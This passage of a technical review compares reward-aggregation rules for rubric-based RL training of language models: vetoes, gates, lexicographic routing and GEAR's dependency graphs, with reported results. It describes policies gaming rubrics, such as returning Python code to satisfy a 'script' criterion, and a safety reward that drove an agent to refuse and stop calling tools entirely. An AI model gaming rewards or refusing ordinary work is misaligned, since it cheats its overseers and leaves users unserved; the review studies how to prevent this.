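where $\delta_k$ is the response's lead on criterion $k$. With $f=0.5$, a four-point lead from a single criterion has a variance of 4, while the same lead spread evenly over four criteria has a variance of 1. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from responses that lead on only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why dropout helps, not as an established mechanism.

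Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout, because at least one copy usually remains. At 50% dropout, two copies are both dropped on only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, and report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. They also tested a simplified version of POW3R, without its category balance or gradual updates. It scored 27.0 in medicine, while the unmodified sum scored 28.2.

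Almost all of these figures come from single training runs. The exception is the 4B medical model, which scored 26.2 in one run with 50% dropout and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The largest medical gain in the paper therefore disappeared in the second run. The gains in science are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Dropout probably protects mainly against judge error. The stronger judge still scored responses with a weighted rubric, so its scores can't show whether dropout prevents the loss of appropriateness. Averaged over many steps, meeting each criterion still adds a fixed amount to the reward, and the model can still raise the reward with least effort by meeting the easy ones.

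## How can one criterion's credit be made to depend on another?

Under a weighted sum, a friendly tone earns its points whether or not the advice is dangerous. To change that, developers can multiply each criterion's credit by a factor that depends on the rest of the response:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k\,s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the judge's score for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The new factor $g_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and if it is always 1, the result is the ordinary sum. The strictest rules set every factor to 0 when one criterion fails. Milder rules set only some factors to 0, or reduce them but keep them above 0.

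### Vetoes

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses vetoes to stop a policy from exploiting loopholes in its rubric. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the response met a criterion by a trick, the judge either rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint that forbids the trick. For example, one user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric only required a script, and the policy returned Python code. The judge then added a constraint that the script must be for a broadcast and not a computer program.

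The reward is the share of criteria met, multiplied by the verdicts on the set $V$ of added constraints:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\Bigr)\prod_{k\in V}s_k$$

Each verdict is 0 or 1, so one broken constraint makes the reward zero. Python code that breaks only the new constraint in a ten-criterion rubric scores 0.9 under a plain average and 0 under the veto. Safe RLHF, by contrast, limits harm only on average.

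Li and colleagues tested the veto on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used Arena-Hard-2.0, which consists of difficult user requests, and two benchmarks that test instruction following.

| Reward | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| New constraints, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| New constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
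| Vetoes, but no reference answer for the judge | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto improved all three scores compared with averaging, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because each run produces its own constraints as the policy changes.

Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it did not. Training with the less reliable decisions (the last row) left the policy worse on two of the three benchmarks than training with the original criteria did. Li and colleagues note that a veto amplifies any mistake in the constraint it enforces.

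### Essential criteria first

Other developers give veto power to a whole class of criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion "essential" or "additional" and multiply the weighted sum by

$$m=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any essential criterion scores below } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential criteria score at least } 0.5 \text{ but below } 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

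A response can therefore fall slightly short on one essential criterion but not on two. Another factor sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages.

Yu and colleagues want additional criteria to count only once the essential ones are met. Their formula is stricter because it also removes credit for the essential criteria that the response did meet. In the ibuprofen rubric, for example, suppose the warning about blood pressure (8 points) and the advice to ask a pharmacist (6) are essential, while suggesting paracetamol (4) and using friendly language (2) are additional.

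| Criteria met | Weighted sum | Only additional credit withheld | Whole reward withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, paracetamol, friendly language | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Warning, pharmacist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Paracetamol, friendly language | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Both gates rank the response that meets the two essential criteria first. But if the gate withholds the whole reward, the policy gets no reward for giving the warning until it also learns to mention the pharmacist.

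Whether a response passes the gate can also depend on the other responses in its group. Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion to make differences within the group easier to see. If three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion, and the cut-off for the stretching is 0.5, the new scores are 0, 0.33 and 1. The middle response, which partly met the criterion, now fails the gate and loses its whole reward.

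They trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on three datasets. Its average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward that only checked final answers. The two rewards also differed in their criteria, judging and scaling, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

### Correctness before everything else

In mathematics, it is easy to decide which criterion comes first. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $q$ and $l$ be scores from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning and for conciseness. A *correctness gate* gives

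$$R=c+c\,q+c\,l$$

Every correct response scores at least 1 and every incorrect one scores 0, so good presentation can't make up for a wrong answer. Among correct responses, though, conciseness can still make up for poor reasoning. A full *lexicographic* order, in which each feature only breaks ties on the ones before it, would prevent that too.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) compared a correctness gate with weighted sums on three mathematics competitions. The weighted sums used GDPO, which standardises the rewards separately before adding them. For each feature in the table, 0% is the untrained model's level and 100% is the best specialist model's level.

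| Rule | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
| Weighted sum, 25 times the weight on correctness | −32% | −2% | 91% |
| Correctness gate, equal weights | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Lexicographic routing | 103% | 103% | 47% |

With equal weights, training on the weighted sum cut the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and accuracy from 71.1% to 55.9%. A weight of 25 on correctness brought accuracy back to 70.0%, slightly below where it started. The gate raised it to about 73.4% without special weights. GDPO's standardisation may explain part of the difference, and each policy comes from one training run, but the gap between the gate and the weighted sums is large.

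The last row of the table describes a way to choose which model corrects a response, so it isn't an aggregation rule in the usual sense. Jang and colleagues first train specialist models to act as teachers. They then check each response against the objectives in order of priority. The first objective the response falls short on determines which teacher corrects it. If the response passes every check, the policy stays as it is. A further step removes any part of a teacher's correction that conflicts with the teachers of higher-priority objectives.

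That step made a large difference in an experiment with five objectives and four teachers. The complete method kept 91% of the specialist's gain in accuracy, compared with 54% without the step and 57% for the simple correctness gate. So the priority order alone protected accuracy no better than the gate did. The complete method left two lower-priority objectives, verification and efficiency of reasoning, slightly below the untrained model's level. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict routing can leave the later objectives with too little training signal, since their teachers act only on responses that pass all the earlier checks.

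### Strict criteria inside one dimension

A violation can also take away a response's score on one feature without changing its scores on the others. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents, which act through tools such as web search and file systems, on four dimensions: choice of tools, inputs to the tools, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. A dimension's score is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the weighted share of its criteria that the agent meets, so it runs from −1 to 1. But some criteria are strict, and failing one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. The reward is the weighted average of the four dimension scores.

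If the penalty is −1, the weights are equal and the other three dimensions are perfect, the agent scores $(-1+1+1+1)/4=0.5$. Good conduct on the other dimensions still offsets much of the violation. A veto would prevent this. Loye and colleagues tested the weights and the choice of dimensions, but not the strict rule, so there is no evidence yet on whether limiting the damage to one dimension helps.

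### Reducing credit instead of removing it

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer rule in its method, GEAR. The paper coined the term *false credit propagation* for cases where a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that would justify them is absent. For example, a response might earn points for its subtle use of evidence even though it got the evidence wrong.

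1. **Score the criteria.** A judge gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the response does what the criterion describes.
2. **Link them.** A graph connects each "parent" criterion to the "child" criteria that depend on it. A *prerequisite* link means that the child makes more sense if the parent is met, and it can be weak or strong. An *activation* link means that the child applies only if the parent holds.
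3. **Set the retention factors.** Each link has a factor $\lambda$, the share of the child's score that survives when the parent is unmet. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for activation.
4. **Adjust the scores.** Working from parents to children, GEAR computes

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\,\in\,\text{parents}(i)}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

5. **Add them up.** The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $\hat q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

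Criteria without parents keep their original scores. For the others, each bracket averages two cases. With probability $\hat q_j$, the parent is met and the child keeps its full score. Otherwise, the child keeps a share $\lambda_{ji}$ of that score.

Suppose the parent scores 0.3 and the child scores 0.9. With a strong prerequisite, the child counts as $0.9\times(0.3+0.7\times0.2)=0.396$.

| Rule | What the child counts |
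|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.9 |
| GEAR, weak prerequisite | 0.648 |
| GEAR, strong prerequisite | 0.396 |
| GEAR, activation | 0.27 |
| Hard gate that fails any parent below 0.5 | 0 |

If the parent's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the hard gate restores the child's full score of 0.9, while GEAR with a strong prerequisite raises the child's score by only about 0.014.

When a child has several parents, the formula treats them as independent, which is only an approximation. Lv and colleagues checked it against an exact calculation on HealthBench, and the two sets of rewards correlated at 0.997.

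They then trained two small models with GRPO, changing only the aggregation rule. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Policy and rule | HealthBench-500 | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weighted sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
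| Llama-3.1-8B, hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 |

The gains are large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation below one point. The policy trained on the weighted sum lost even though the final test was an ordinary rubric score, which should have favoured it. One explanation is that the small judge used in training often gave credit that a better judge wouldn't, and GEAR removed some of it. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the GEAR policy's response in 72.9% of the pairs they didn't call a tie. However, they judged how well the responses fit the rubric and didn't check the facts as experts.

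Lv and colleagues achieved more than half of GEAR's gain without a new formula by writing the conditions into the text of the child criteria and then using the weighted sum. Averaged over both models and all three benchmarks, this scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original wording and 73.3 for GEAR.

### Who draws the graph?

A language model, Qwen3-8B, builds the graph from the question and the rubric before training starts. It first labels each criterion as a core requirement, an extra, a penalty or a condition of applicability. These labels determine which pairs can be linked, and the model then selects the type of link, if any, for each of those pairs. A program deletes invalid links and breaks any loops. The graph is the same for every response to a question, and on HealthBench it has about one link per criterion.

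Two people checked 180 of the links. They found that 91.7% were real dependencies and that 87.3% of those were of the right type, so about 80% of the links were correct in both respects. Nobody measured how many dependencies the model missed.

A missing link does limited damage because the child keeps the credit it would have had in the weighted sum, but a false link can take away deserved credit. When Lv and colleagues connected the criteria at random, the Qwen policy's HealthBench score was 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7. The score was 60.4 when they kept the real links but gave them all the same retention factor, so most of the benefit came from linking the right criteria.

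False links are especially worrying when the child is a penalty. The instructions for drawing the graph include this example of an activation link:

- **Parent:** the response mentions that the patient is pregnant.
- **Child:** the response recommends a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy.

Suppose the penalty is 10 points, and the judge is 95% sure that a response recommends such a medicine. If the response overlooks the pregnancy, so that the parent scores only 0.05, the penalty shrinks from 9.5 points to less than half a point. The response avoids most of the penalty because it made a more basic mistake. The condition should be whether the patient *is* pregnant, which depends on the conversation, not on what the response mentions.

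### What GEAR can't express

For a child with weight $w$, one parent and retention factor $\lambda$, we can multiply out GEAR's formula:

$$w\,\hat q_{\text{child}}=\lambda w\,p_{\text{child}}+(1-\lambda)\,w\,p_{\text{child}}\,p_{\text{parent}}$$

This is a weighted sum with one interaction term, like the multilinear form in decision theory. But its two coefficients, $\lambda w$ and $(1-\lambda)w$, can't have opposite signs, so the parent criterion can change how much the child criterion counts, but not whether meeting it raises or lowers the total.

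The confidence table requires such a reversal. Its formula was $4+3A-3C+6AC$, so confidence subtracts three points from an inaccurate response and adds three to an accurate one. The closest GEAR can get is to give confidence three points in an accurate response and none in an inaccurate one. A confident mistake then scores the same as a hedged one, although it is worse. A developer who uses GEAR would have to add a separate penalty for confident mistakes.

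GEAR also can't express alternatives. In the case of the baby with a fever, a response could either ask for more details or cover the likely situations, and doing one should greatly reduce the credit for the other. In GEAR, a parent criterion that is met never reduces the credit for another criterion. Lv and colleagues list both kinds of relation among the method's limits, along with mutually exclusive criteria and loops.

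A general interaction term, $w_{ij}s_is_j$, has no such restriction, because its coefficient can be positive or negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model called Rubicon, proposes pairwise terms for criteria that strengthen or weaken one another. It also proposes three other departures from the weighted sum: a veto for critical failures, diminishing returns for a dimension that already scores well (as in the log-sigmoid transformation), and a non-linear mapping that magnifies the differences between high-scoring responses. The paper describes the pairwise terms only in outline, without a formula or a way to choose the coefficients, and reports no experiment that isolates them, so Rubicon's results are not evidence that pairwise terms work.

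### Why did hard gating lose to the sum?

Hard gating did worse than the weighted sum on all three benchmarks in the GEAR experiments, but all-or-nothing groups of criteria did better than the sum in the study that introduced ProRubric. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Hard gating | Groups in their original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Medical rubrics used in training | By physicians, about 11 criteria each | Generated automatically, about 30 criteria each |
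| Judge's task | A separate verdict on each criterion | One verdict on each group |
| What a failure costs | The credit for dependent criteria | The credit for the whole group |
| HealthBench score, compared with the sum | 54.6 against 56.7 | 33.8 against 32.1 |
| Appropriateness, compared with the sum | Not measured | 34.9 against 26.0 |

The choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation, because the groups also outperformed the sum on the ordinary HealthBench score, though only by 1.7 points. The judging seems more important. When the judge gave both the parent and the child at least 0.5, a gate should have kept most of the child's credit, but Lv and colleagues found that hard gating kept only 19% of it. This may be because the judge's yes-or-no verdict sometimes didn't match its own probability, or because the child had another parent that failed.

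So this gate mostly took away credit that the responses deserved, at least according to the judge. GEAR kept only 27% in the same test, which makes its much better results harder to explain. In a smaller set of human-labelled cases, hard gating kept 23% and GEAR kept 65%, which fits the training results better.

The judge gave each group of related criteria a single verdict, so a mistake on one criterion couldn't spread through a chain of separate verdicts. Strictness doesn't seem to explain the benefit, since partial credit worked about as well. Researchers would have to apply both rules to the same rubrics with the same judge to settle the question.

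### One wrong verdict

Suppose a response meets every criterion, but the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the response loses 5% of its reward on average, however many criteria there are. If failing any one of $m$ veto criteria sets the reward to zero, and the errors are independent, the response loses its whole reward with probability $1-0.95^m$, which is 5% with one veto, 14% with three and 40% with ten.

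The judge that Yu and colleagues trained assessed 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, even though each response had only about three. Under a weighted sum, an error on one criterion affects only that criterion's share of the reward, but if the criterion is essential, the gate can remove the whole reward.

This suggests using vetoes only for criteria the judge can check reliably. The correctness gate in mathematics, which relies on an answer check, worked well, and so did CARE when its judge could compare each suspected trick with a reference answer. The two rules in this section that did worse than the plain average or sum were CARE without reference answers and hard gating with a small judge, and both relied on doubtful verdicts.

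### Ties at zero

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt if every response gets zero. If each response passes a gate 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. With sixteen responses, the probability is still 44%. The policy has the most to learn from these hard prompts, but the veto gives every failed response zero, however close it came to passing.

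Softer rules reduce the problem because they leave some credit to compare. GEAR removes credit only from the dependent criteria, so a response still earns credit for meeting a basic one. The routing method of Jang and colleagues avoids the problem by sending all the answers in a group to the teacher for correctness if every one is wrong. That teacher then shows the policy what to write. This requires a teacher that is better at the task than the policy.

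### Safe because it does nothing

A veto on dangerous advice never affects a response that gives no advice. In the ibuprofen rubric, a reply that only tells the man to ask his pharmacist earns 6 of the 20 points, or 0.3, while one that only explains the risk to his blood pressure earns 0.4 if it isn't vetoed. If the judge finds something dangerous in that explanation more than a quarter of the time, rightly or wrongly, the explanation's expected reward falls below 0.3, and the policy earns more by referring him to the pharmacist.

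Loye and colleagues tested a reward that encourages this. For harmful requests, which made up 85% of their training data, it gave credit only if the agent finished its reply, refused, and called no tools. This lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's average risk score from 37.1% to 24.6%, compared with 28.2% under RUBAS. But the model's accuracy at calling tools for ordinary tasks fell from 68.4% to zero, and the same collapse occurred in all three training runs. An agent that can't use its tools also can't do harm with them, so the broken model would have looked better on safety score alone.

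The collapse involved repetitive text or missing tool calls, so it went well beyond learning to refuse. It did not occur on Qwen3-8B, where the same reward left accuracy on ordinary tasks at 80.8%, slightly above the 79.5% for RUBAS.

Rewarding helpfulness as well as safety encourages the policy to keep answering. When Loye and colleagues removed the helpfulness dimension from RUBAS, tool-calling accuracy fell by 2.1 points and the safety score rose slightly. A veto weakens this incentive because it cancels the helpfulness points whenever the judge finds a violation. A developer who adds a veto should therefore test the policy on harmless requests that look dangerous, to detect needless refusals.
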